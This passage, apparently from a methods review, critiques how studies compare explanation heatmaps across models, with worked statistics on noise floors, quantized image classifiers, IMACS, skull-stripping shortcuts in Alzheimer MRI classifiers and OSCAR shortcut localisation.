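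For photographs, the equivalent baseline compares heatmaps of mismatched images, such as f's heatmap for one photograph and g's heatmap for another. Choosing both photographs from the same class, such as dogs, makes the test stricter because they tend to share a layout.

Chlenski and colleagues also ran each model five times on the same text. They measure similarity, so they call the shuffled result a noise floor and the result of repeated runs a ceiling. On a distance scale the order reverses, and the repeated runs give the noise floor.

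Suppose each measured heatmap is a stable part plus independent noise. If two runs of f have a correlation of ρ_f, then ρ_f is the share of the heatmap's variance that belongs to the stable part. Since noise weakens correlations, even if f and g have identical stable parts,

r² ≤ ρ_f · ρ_g.

Two runs of the language model GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.953, and two runs of GPT-4.1 had 0.958. This limits the r² between the two models to 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913, the lowest limit for any pair. Dividing each pair's r² by its own limit raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

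The amount of noise also depends on the measure. GPT-4o's two runs had a Spearman correlation of only 0.869 because noise reordered the many segments that had almost no effect.

Results can also depend on the date of the run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeats, but their correlation with a run from about two months earlier was 0.925 because the service had changed. A researcher who collects one model's heatmaps in spring and another's in summer needs to measure the noise floor with repeated runs that span the same period.

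With both reference points, a similarity S can be placed on a scale from chance to perfect repeatability:

position = (S − S_chance) / (S_repeat − S_chance).

For the language models, this is roughly (0.451 − 0.175) / (0.913 − 0.175), or 0.37.

A simple rule that uses no model can be a stricter baseline than chance. Among the one-third of questions where Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended most on a single sentence, the same passage sentence had the most influence on both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time. Chance agreement would be 29%, but choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match GPT-4o 63% of the time. For photographs, the baseline can be an edge detector or a blob in the centre of the image.

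Chlenski and colleagues also warn against directly comparing agreement on predictions with agreement on explanations. Across all questions, the median r² between models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for explanations. But much of the agreement on predictions came from the models giving high scores to questions whose answer is "true" and low scores to the rest. Among questions whose answer is "false", the median was 0.407 for predictions and 0.429 for explanations. Two image classifiers can also appear to agree much more on predictions than on heatmaps because the classes are easy to tell apart.

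### Compressing a model

Compression is a smaller change than a new architecture, since the compressed network starts from the original's weights. Rabbi and colleagues tested it on two small tasks: telling pizza from steak in 1,250 photographs, and motorbikes from bicycles in 1,000. They rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits with a method that keeps each layer's output close to the original. Each cell below gives the average similarity to the full-precision network's heatmaps, first at 8 bits and then at 4. The IoU compares the top 20% of pixels in each heatmap, and two random selections of that size would score about 0.11.

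| Network | Grad-CAM, Pearson | Grad-CAM, IoU | LIME, Pearson | LIME, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 / 0.975 | 0.881 / 0.876 | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.799 / 0.780 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 / 0.958 | 0.882 / 0.778 | 0.963 / 0.831 | 0.692 / 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 / 0.715 | 0.641 / 0.482 | 0.825 / 0.556 | 0.432 / 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.571 / 0.506 | 0.384 / 0.284 | 0.168 / 0.146 |
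| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 / 0.593 | 0.473 / 0.426 | 0.228 / 0.109 | 0.143 / 0.128 |

DenseNet161's LIME heatmaps at 8 bits have a correlation of 0.987 with the originals but an IoU of only 0.799, which means that they share about 89% of their top pixels. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so when a patch near the cut-off drops slightly in rank, all its pixels leave the top 20%. This lowers the IoU noticeably but hardly affects the correlation.

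At 8 bits, EfficientNet-B0's LIME heatmaps share about 25% of their top pixels with the originals, compared with 20% expected for random heatmaps. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that compression severely changed the evidence this network uses, but they don't report how well two LIME runs on the uncompressed network agree. If two such runs had a correlation of 0.25, the correlation of 0.228 after compression would show almost no effect, whereas if they had a correlation of 0.95, the effect would be very large. DenseNet161's high scores don't show how well EfficientNet-B0's runs would agree, because the amount of noise in LIME depends on the network.

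Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, so its correlation of 0.670 for EfficientNet-B0 is better evidence of a real change. In one photograph of a bicycle, the network's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits, and its heatmap spread beyond the bicycle's frame. Rabbi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kerkouri and colleagues that found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive to low-precision training, a different kind of compression.

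Some of the change may have a cause other than rounding. For DenseNet161, the 8-bit Grad-CAM heatmaps are closer to the 4-bit heatmaps (correlation 0.995) than to the originals (0.977), even though rounding to 8 bits disturbs the weights much less than rounding to 4 bits. The 4-bit heatmaps have a correlation of 0.975 with the originals. Both compressed versions seem to share a difference from the original that has little to do with the number of bits. Running the network through the same conversion software without rounding any weights would show whether the software is responsible.

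Averages can also hide a few large changes. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlation at 8 bits has a mean of 0.977 and a standard deviation of 0.147. These figures would be nearly the same (0.977 and 0.150) if 2.3% of the photographs had a correlation of 0 and the rest had 1. The real distribution may look different, but the heatmaps for a few photographs must have changed a lot, and someone checking a compressed model would want to see those first.

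The faithfulness scores mostly changed little, as they did for EfficientNet-B0's LIME heatmaps. For DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM, the gap between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.368 at full precision and 0.364 at 4 bits. But VGG19's gap with LIME fell from 0.425 to 0.336, and MobileNetV2's rose from 0.056 to 0.125. Rabbi and colleagues interpret the general stability as a sign that compression does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that EfficientNet-B0's evidence changed almost completely.

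Similar faithfulness scores don't show which of these conclusions is right, because each heatmap can be faithful to its own model. A direct test would be to black out the regions ranked highest in the original model's heatmap and measure how far the compressed model's confidence falls. If it falls as far as it does when the compressed model's own top regions are blacked out, the compressed model still depends on the regions highlighted for the original model.

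### Photographs whose label changed

Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at photographs that the full-precision network classified correctly and the compressed one got wrong. For these photographs, the two networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps were negatively correlated. At 8 bits, the average correlation ranged across networks from −0.626 to −0.051 on food and from −0.358 to −0.108 on vehicles. The average IoU was generally below 0.12, about the chance level. They conclude that when compression changes a prediction, the network usually relies on different parts of the picture.

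Whether that follows depends on which class each heatmap explains, and the paper doesn't specify this for the Grad-CAM heatmaps. If each heatmap explains its own network's prediction, one explains "pizza" and the other "steak". With only two classes, anything that raises the probability of pizza lowers the probability of steak by the same amount, so training pushes the final weights for the two classes in opposite directions.

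Suppose a network's weighted sum of feature maps for "pizza" is (3, 1, −2, −2), and the sum for "steak" is the exact opposite. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap for "pizza" is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the heatmap for "steak" is (0, 0, 2, 2). The heatmaps have a correlation of −0.82 and no overlap, although they come from the same network and the same photograph. If each heatmap explains the network's top prediction, a tiny change in the weights could switch a close decision from pizza to steak and produce this result without any shift in the evidence. Computing the heatmap for "pizza" in both the original and the changed network would avoid the problem.

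A small change in the weights is most likely to flip predictions that were already uncertain, and heatmaps for such photographs may be less stable to begin with. A fairer comparison group would be photographs with equally uncertain original predictions that did not flip.

### Testing differences photograph by photograph

Some photographs produce similar heatmaps under almost any change to a model, and others don't. This variation can hide a consistent difference in how closely two conditions match the full-precision heatmaps, unless the researcher compares the conditions on each photograph.

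| Photograph | 8 bits | 4 bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The similarities vary by more than 0.1 around their means, so a test that treats the columns as separate groups finds no clear difference (t = 0.6). The differences themselves have a standard deviation s of only 0.01. A paired test uses them directly:

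t = mean difference / (s / √n) = 0.05 / (0.01 / √5) ≈ 11.

The paired effect size, Cohen's d, is the mean difference divided by s, which is 5 here. If the differences are far from normally distributed, the researcher can randomly flip their signs many times and count how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Five photographs allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06.

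Rabbi and colleagues used paired tests to check whether 8-bit networks stay closer to the originals than 4-bit networks do. For LIME correlations, the effect size d was 3.12 for ResNet18, a large and consistent effect. It was 0.45 for DenseNet161, although the average correlation fell only from 0.987 to 0.984. A moderate effect size can therefore accompany a negligible change in correlation, so a paper should report both.

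They report p < 0.001 throughout, including for DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM, where d was only 0.03 for the Pearson correlation. A paired t-test can't produce that p-value, because even with all 2,250 photographs, t would be 0.03 × √2250, or about 1.4. When the differences were not normally distributed, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on ranks. It can give a low p-value if most photographs favour 8 bits by a tiny amount and a few outliers inflate the standard deviation.

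To test whether compression changed the heatmaps at all, the comparison should be with the noise floor. For photograph x_i, let f and f* be two runs or trainings of the original and g the compressed version:

D_i = d(h_f(x_i), h_g(x_i)) − d(h_f(x_i), h_f*(x_i)).

A positive average D means that compression moved the heatmaps further than noise did. For LIME, f* can be the same network explained with new random samples. If the question is whether compression moves the heatmaps further than ordinary retraining does, f* should be a network trained with another seed.

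More photographs make a conclusion about the networks tested more certain, but they don't show that it holds for other networks of the same design. If a researcher trains one DenseNet161 and one EfficientNet-B0 and compares them on 1,000 photographs, the sample contains only one network of each design. To claim that DenseNet161 withstands compression better, the researcher should train several networks of each design, average D over the photographs for each network, and treat those averages as the data points.

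### IMACS

A distance can show that two models use different evidence, but not what the difference is, and average heatmaps of ordinary photographs are usually too blurred to reveal it. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) groups pieces of photographs by appearance instead of location.

IMACS (Image Model Attribution Comparison Summaries) selects 100 photographs for each model, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for and against the class of interest. It divides each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and uses a gradient-based method to pick the five most important squares. It then calculates each square's Shapley value, a measure of how much the class score depends on the square, averaged over different combinations of the other squares. It removes squares by blurring them. Picking five squares first saves computation by reducing the number of combinations from 65,536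 to 32.

A third network then converts the squares from both models into lists of features, and a clustering algorithm groups squares with similar features. Within each group, IMACS compares the average Shapley value for the two models. It shows the groups with the largest differences first, along with their squares.

Schoop and colleagues trained one flower classifier on ordinary photographs and another on a set in which half the sunflower pictures had a watermark at a random position. The classifiers scored 94.9% and 91.8% on their own test sets. When the researchers put watermarks on half the test pictures of every flower, the ordinary classifier scored 95.1% and the other fell to 79.6%. IMACS put most of the watermarks into one group. This group's average importance for "sunflower" was near zero for the ordinary classifier, but higher than that of any group of flower parts for the other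 classifier.

The IMACS paper also compared two classifiers of aerial and satellite images, one trained on European land and one on American land. The European model was 93.3% accurate on its own test set but only 38.7% accurate on the American images. For the class "residential", IMACS showed that the European model gave high importance to squares of greenery, while the American model responded to features such as angled roofs and small buildings next to green areas. Nobody had planted this difference, though the large drop in accuracy had already shown that something was wrong.

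As a basic check, Schoop and colleagues compared a trained classifier with an untrained one. The untrained classifier's average importance was close to zero in every group. This test is easy to pass, because blurring parts of a picture may barely change an untrained network's output. A harder test would compare two classifiers that differ only in their random seed. IMACS should find little difference between them, and any difference it did find would be the noise floor for the watermark result.

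The two averages within a group also come from different squares, because IMACS selects photographs and squares separately for each model. A group could therefore show a difference because one model's sample contained clearer watermarks. Calculating both models' Shapley values for every square in the group would remove this problem and allow a paired test. The method also discards the position of each square, so it would not detect that a model relied on a kind of object only when it appeared in one corner.

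## Models trained on different versions of the input

People usually clean medical scans before training classifiers on them, and the cleaning can change what a classifier learns. Tinauer and colleagues studied this with 990 brain scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). They trained each model on its own version of the scans, so the distance between two models' heatmaps combines the effects of the input and the training.

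### Eight versions of a brain scan

Four of the eight input versions show the whole head. The other four are skull-stripped, meaning that software has removed the skull and everything else around the brain. In each group, one version keeps its grey levels and three are black and white, with every voxel above a brightness threshold turned white. The three thresholds are 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. The lowest keeps the most tissue, so a skull-stripped scan at that threshold is close to a solid silhouette of the brain.

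Tinauer and colleagues trained the same small 3D convolutional network 30 times on each version, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. They kept all of a person's scans in the same part of each division. They used the best run on skull-stripped grey scans, version A2, as the reference, and compared its LRP heatmaps with those from the run on each other version that had the same data division and starting weights.

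| Version | Accuracy | RMSE | Pearson | MSSIM | EMD | IoU, top 40% | IoU, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: whole head, grey | 71.1% | 10.78 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 8.44 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| B1: whole head, 13.75% | 62.5% | 3.85 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| C1: whole head, 27.5% | 72.7% | 4.77 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| D1: whole head, 41.25% | 78.0% | 6.17 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
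| A2: brain only, grey | 81.6% | reference | | | | | |
| B2: brain only, 13.75% | 78.1% | 2.79 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C2: brain only, 27.5% | 79.6% | 3.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| D2: brain only, 41.25% | 81.6% | 3.72 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The accuracies are averages over all runs that converged. The two IoU columns appear to compare the smallest sets of voxels that hold 40% and 10% of the total relevance.

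### Six measures, two different orders

The three black-and-white, brain-only versions are closest to A2 by RMSE, Pearson correlation and both IoUs, but not by MSSIM or EMD. B1 is closer to A2 than D2 is by MSSIM (0.87 against 0.80), and twice as close by EMD. But B1's Pearson correlation with A2 is only 0.08, against 0.51 for D2, and its hottest regions hardly overlap A2's.

The measures fall into two groups according to how they rank the seven versions. MSSIM and EMD give almost the same order (Spearman correlation 0.96), and so do Pearson and the 40% IoU (0.89), but the MSSIM and Pearson orders correlate at only 0.36. Someone with only the MSSIM column would conclude that leaving the skull in makes little difference as long as the scan is black and white.

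The high MSSIM for B1 probably reflects how faint the heatmaps are. Tinauer and colleagues rescaled each heatmap by its minimum and maximum, but an RMSE of 3.85 can't come from scores between 0 and 1, so their scale must have been larger. Suppose it ran from 0 to 255, as in ordinary image files. The usual SSIM constant C₂ is then (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. B1's RMSE and Pearson correlation imply that the variances of the two heatmaps add up to at most about

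3.85² / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 16.1.

In a window where the two heatmaps have zero covariance, the contrast and structure factors of SSIM multiply to C₂ / (V + C₂), where V is the sum of the two variances in that window. The average over all windows is then at least 58.5 / (16.1 + 58.5) ≈ 0.78, so two unrelated heatmaps this faint could score 0.78 or more on the product of these two factors.

The same calculation for D2 gives a minimum of 0.67, because its heatmaps can vary more. This is consistent with the reversed order of B1 and D2, but it is inferred from published averages and depends on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the minimum for B1 would be 0.36, and windows that are empty in both heatmaps would have to account for much of the rest.

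EMD may have the same weakness. Two patterns in the figures suggest, but don't prove, that it was computed with the version that compares lists of scores and ignores position. First, if EMD measured movement in voxels, a value of 0.50 would mean that at least half of the heat in B1 lies in the same voxels as in A2, because any heat that moves must travel at least one voxel. That is hard to reconcile with a 40% IoU of 0.02. Second, the version that ignores position can't exceed RMSE, and every EMD in the table is below the RMSE beside it.

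If this is right, we can infer little about location from A1's large distances. A1 has an MSSIM of 0.25 and an EMD of 8.44, but its Pearson correlation and IoUs are slightly better than B1's. The distances may be large only because A1's heatmaps have a larger amount of faint heat spread across the head.

### Voxels that cannot hold heat

Skull-stripping confines the heatmap to the brain. The LRP rule in this study passes relevance to each voxel in proportion to its positive contribution, and the voxels outside the brain contribute nothing because their value is zero. This makes the heatmaps of all four brain-only versions more alike than they would otherwise be, regardless of what the models learned.

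Suppose the brain fills a share b of the scan, and two heatmaps have unrelated scores inside the brain, each with mean m and standard deviation s. Including the empty voxels outside, their expected Pearson correlation is

r = (1 − b) / (1 − b + (s/m)²).

With b = 0.2 and s = m, the expected correlation is 0.44. If the heat in the second heatmap is instead spread over the whole head, and the head fills half the scan, the expected correlation drops to 0.19. The reported correlations are 0.51 to 0.58 for the brain-only versions and 0.08 to 0.23 for the whole-head versions. Most of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from the empty voxels. The size of this effect depends on how uneven the heat is. With s = 2m, for example, the 0.44 falls to 0.17. Calculating the correlation over brain voxels alone would avoid the problem.

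This may also explain why B2 is closest to A2 on four of the six measures, a result that surprised Tinauer and colleagues. B2 keeps the most tissue, so it has the fewest black voxels inside the brain where A2 can have heat and B2 can't.

The IoUs are stronger evidence of similarity, because the hottest regions of the brain-only versions overlap far more than the shared outline of the brain would explain. If the heat inside the brain follows an exponential distribution, for which s = m, the hottest 13% of brain voxels hold 40% of the heat and the hottest 2% hold 10%. Random sets of those sizes have IoUs of about 0.07 and 0.01, while the brain-only versions have IoUs of 0.24 to 0.31 for the larger regions and 0.15 to 0.17 for the smaller ones.

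The study does not report how much heatmaps differ between separate training runs of the same model, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between A2's and C2's heatmaps comes from removing the grey levels. Its row for A2 compares that model's heatmaps with themselves, which gives perfect scores by definition. The study could have compared pairs of A2 runs with different starting weights instead, since its design includes up to 30 such pairs that share the same test scans.

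### Outline, shrinkage or software artefact

Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the outline of the brain, which skull-stripping turns into a sharp edge, and hardly use the texture of grey and white matter. The preprint of the study, *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), names the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until Pfungst found it was responding to its questioner's cues.

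The accuracies are good evidence for part of this conclusion. The B2 images show little more than a silhouette of the brain, yet the network trained on them reaches 78.1% accuracy, only 3.5 percentage points below A2. With the same threshold applied to the whole head, accuracy is 62.5%. So the brain's silhouette carries most of the information needed to reach A2's accuracy. This doesn't show that the A2 network uses the silhouette, because it could rely on texture while the B2 network relies on shape, and both could be right about equally often. Evidence that the A2 network uses the silhouette has to come from the heatmaps, and the overlap of their hottest regions supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

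The accuracies also don't show that texture adds nothing. Tinauer and colleagues used McNemar tests, which compare two models using only the scans that exactly one of them classifies correctly. After correcting for 600 comparisons, they found few significant differences between A2 and the other brain-only versions. A test set of 15% of the scans contains 297 scans. If A2 alone classified 25 of them correctly and B2 alone classified 15 correctly, A2 would be 3.4 points more accurate, about the gap in the table, but the p-value would be 0.15 even before correction. There are also several scans per person, so the test set provides less independent evidence than 297 scans of different people would.

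*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a similar gain from skull-stripping, which raised the accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%. However, the paper attributes the gain to the removal of noise and irrelevant features. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this explanation from a shortcut, since either could produce the gain. The result for B2 makes the shortcut more plausible, because a near-silhouette has lost most of the detail inside the brain as well as the skull.

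It is less clear whether the outline is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so part of the outline may be a real sign of the disease, and a model that used shrinkage would be doing roughly what a radiologist does. Tinauer and colleagues warped every scan onto a standard template, which removes some differences in size and shape, but they note that this does not fully compensate for shrinkage. The outline could also contain errors that the skull-stripping software makes more often on patients' brains than on healthy ones, which would be a problem if the model used them.

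D1 reaches 78.0% without skull-stripping, so a network can do nearly as well without the edge that the software creates. D1's threshold may darken the fluid around the brain enough to reveal the outline anyway.

Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) found in *An unexpected confounder* that brain shape plays a part in how networks classify scans from different databases, even when it should not. This separate evidence makes the explanation by Tinauer and colleagues more believable, but it doesn't show what the A2 model uses.

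A direct test would change the brain's outline and keep the tissue inside it. A researcher could shave two voxels off the edge of the brain, or strip the skull with different software, and record how much the A2 model's "Alzheimer's" score changes. Blurring the tissue inside an unchanged outline would test whether the model relies on texture. If changing the outline moved the score a lot and blurring the tissue hardly moved it, the model would depend on the outline, whatever its heatmaps look like.

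### Scalp, surface and deep tissue

An earlier study by the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), had suggested that the outline plays a role. The group trained nine models on 642 scans from a single scanner, one for each combination of three ways of aligning the scans and three ways of training, and compared the models' average heatmaps by eye.

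| Training | Where most of the heat lay | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Scalp and skull | 71.3–77.6% |
| Brain only | Surface of the brain | 77.7–82.1% |
| Whole head, with a reward for heat inside the brain | Deep tissue beside the ventricles | 80.7–86.2% |

The alignment method made little visible difference to the heatmaps, although it changed the balanced accuracy of the whole-head models by more than six points. A logistic regression that used only the volumes of the brain, grey matter and ventricles reached 82.0%, about as good as the best ordinary network. This fits the idea that the networks mostly measure shrinkage.

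The reward in the third method is part of the training loss. The program computes an LRP heatmap R for each training scan and adds

−Σ R_i M_i

to the loss, where M_i is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. The total relevance is fixed, so more heat inside the brain means less outside. The researchers also accepted only models with at least 90% of their relevance inside the brain. The absence of heat on the scalp is therefore a result of the training method and not a discovery about the disease. But M covers the whole brain, including its surface, so nothing in the reward required the heat to move to deep tissue.

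The 2022 study also provides a rough check on the assumption that heat is exponentially distributed. In the brain-only models, the hottest 10% of voxels held about 35% of the relevance, compared with the 33% expected under an exponential distribution.

### Region totals

An atlas, which divides a standard brain into named regions, can turn "most of the heat is on the scalp" into numbers. After scaling a heatmap p to sum to 1, the total for region k is

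T_k = Σ p_i over all voxels i in region k.

Suppose two models have these totals:

| | Scalp and skull | Brain surface | Deep tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model f | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Model g | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The L1 distance between the region totals is 0.8, so at least 40% of the heat lies in a different region. The totals also show which regions gained or lost heat, which a distance between voxels does not. They tolerate small alignment errors, since a one-voxel shift matters only at a region's border. But grouping voxels can lower an L1 distance and never raise it, and even two heatmaps with no hot voxel in common can have identical totals.

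Large regions tend to have large totals because they contain more voxels. If deep tissue makes up 5% of the head and receives 20% of model g's heat, its average voxel is four times as hot as the average voxel overall, even though the brain surface has the higher total. Comparing totals shows where most of the evidence lies, while dividing each total by the region's size shows where the evidence is most concentrated.

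### OSCAR

Region scores can also help identify which shortcut a model uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, which compares three models: the model under test, a baseline trained for the same task on more balanced data, and a model that predicts an attribute the test model should not use, such as a person's sex. If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, the regions it ranks highly should resemble those of the sex classifier more than the baseline can explain.

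OSCAR reduces each model's heatmaps to one list of region ranks, using each region's median rank over all test images. Write r_TS for the correlation between the test model's list and the sex classifier's, r_TB for test model and baseline, and r_SB for sex classifier and baseline. The partial correlation is

ρ = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √( (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²) ).

If r_TS is 0.6, r_TB is 0.5 and r_SB is 0.4, then ρ is 0.50. The resemblance of both the test model and the sex classifier to the baseline accounts for some of their similarity to each other, but most of it remains.

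Achara and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts into their training data. They trained a hair-colour classifier on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. They did the same with sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For Alzheimer's disease, the training scans came from 174 healthy women, 4 healthy men, 2 women with the disease and 140 men with it. With the network ResNet50 and Grad-CAM heatmaps, the partial correlations were 0.96 to 0.97 for hair colour, 0.90 to 0.92 for X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans divided into 95 atlas regions.

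Zero is too low a baseline for these values. Suppose all three models use the same regions and their lists differ only by independent noise of equal size, so that every pair has the same correlation r. The partial correlation is then

(r − r²) / (1 − r²) = r / (1 + r),

which is 0.47 when r = 0.9. The baseline's own noise prevents it from accounting for everything the other two share. A partial correlation of 0.4 could therefore arise with no shortcut at all. The reported values are well above 0.5, the most that this kind of noise could produce.

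Varying the strength of the shortcut gives more convincing evidence. As Achara and colleagues added more blond men and more women with other hair colours to the training data, the partial correlation fell and eventually became negative. For X-rays, it fell towards zero. They interpret the negative values as a sign that the shortcut is confined to particular areas of the face. But a test model trained on nearly balanced data closely resembles the baseline, so little remains after subtracting what the two share, and a correlation does not depend on the size of that remainder.

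The method also shows which regions contribute most to ρ. Achara and colleagues tested this by weakening the test model's features in regions linked to the sex classifier and strengthening those in regions linked to the baseline. For the hair-colour ResNet50, accuracy on the worst-classified group (one combination of sex and hair colour) rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to random positions, it averaged 21.1%. This supports the map of the shortcut much more directly than a correlation does. On the X-rays, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3. Fixed weights may have helped less there because pleural fluid has no fixed position in the images.

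Their three models were trained on different selections of images, not on different versions of the same images. The regional comparison would also work for A2 and B2, but it would need a third model to represent the suspected cue. A network that predicts brain mask volume might be suitable.

### Correlations between smooth maps

To get a p-value, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often a shuffle produces a correlation as strong as the observed one. This treats the regions as independent, but heatmaps are usually smooth, so neighbouring regions have similar scores. Two smooth maps are therefore much more likely to correlate by chance than two shuffled ones.

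A ring of eight cells shows how much this matters. Let

u = (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3)

v = (3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2).

Their Pearson correlation is 0.67. If v's cells are shuffled at random, the correlation is at least that high about 5% of the time, which looks like fairly good evidence of a relationship. If v is instead rotated around the ring, which keeps its shape, three of the eight positions give a correlation of 0.67 or more, so the p-value is 0.375.

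Brain researchers use a spin test for the same purpose. They project a map of the brain's outer layer onto a sphere, rotate it by a random amount, and recalculate its correlation with the other map. They repeat this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of rotations that produce a correlation at least as high as the original. Each rotated map keeps its smoothness and range of scores, but its high-scoring areas land in random places.

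The spin test suits the brain's surface but not a whole scan, because deep structures have no natural place on the sphere. For a full 3D heatmap, a researcher can instead generate random maps with the same smoothness. One way is to split the heatmap into waves of different lengths, shift each wave by a random amount, and add them up again. This spreads heat into the air around the head, so the method must be adjusted to keep the random maps inside the brain.

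For OSCAR, the choice of test would mainly affect weak correlations, because the values above 0.9 would remain significant either way. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 = 49 cells for the images in the study, but one version of the analysis enlarges the heatmap and divides it into 256 regions. Shuffling 256 regions gives chance correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.06. With 49 independent cells it would be 0.14, and with smooth heatmaps it would be higher still. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore more than three standard deviations from zero with 256 regions, but less than one and a half with 49 independent cells.

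Even a spin test can't rule out a shared dependence on anatomy. If two models have heat along the surface of the brain because the image has strong edges there, rotating or randomizing one map removes the overlap, so the original correlation will look significant. Tinauer and colleagues note that convolutional networks seem to focus on high-contrast regions. A stricter test would remove from both heatmaps whatever an edge detector's output predicts, then correlate what remains.

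### Crossing the models and the inputs

None of these tests separates the effect of the scan version from the effect of training on it. Separating them requires every model to process every version. With eight models and eight versions, each person's scan produces 64 heatmaps instead of eight. This takes little compute compared with training the study's 240 networks.

Two models and two versions of the input are enough to show the calculation. Let f be the model trained on grey scans and g the model trained on black-and-white scans. Each cell gives the share of heat that falls on the surface of the brain.

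| | Grey scan | Black-and-white scan |
|---|---|---|
| Model f | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Model g | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When each model receives only its own kind of scan, the shares are 0.8 and 0.5, a difference of 0.3. Changing the scan lowers the share by 0.1 in f and by 0 in g, an average of 0.05. Changing the model lowers it by 0.3 on grey scans and by 0.2 on black-and-white scans, an average of 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.3, so in this example most of the difference comes from training. The same calculation works for every voxel of a heatmap, as long as the researcher subtracts the heatmaps before applying a distance measure, because distances do not generally add up.

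Changing the scan affected f but not g, but the averages don't show this. This interaction is 0.1 here. If the interaction is large compared with the averages, the effect of changing the scan depends on the model, and no single figure describes that effect well.

The main weakness is that in half of these cells the model is given a kind of input it wasn't trained on, which can make its heatmap erratic. The accuracy in each cell is a first check. If f is right 81% of the time on grey scans and 79% on black-and-white ones, its heatmaps for both are worth comparing. If its accuracy on the black-and-white scans falls to 50%, the comparison is little evidence of how f normally works. Running the whole-head model on brain-only scans adds another problem, because LRP can't assign heat to the deleted scalp, however much the model relied on it in whole-head scans.

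If an additional network were trained on a random mixture of all eight versions, none of them would be outside its training distribution. The difference between its heatmaps for the grey and black-and-white copies of one scan would then measure the effect of the input alone. But this network may rely on what the versions have in common, such as the outline of the brain, and could depend less on grey levels than a network trained only on scans that have them.
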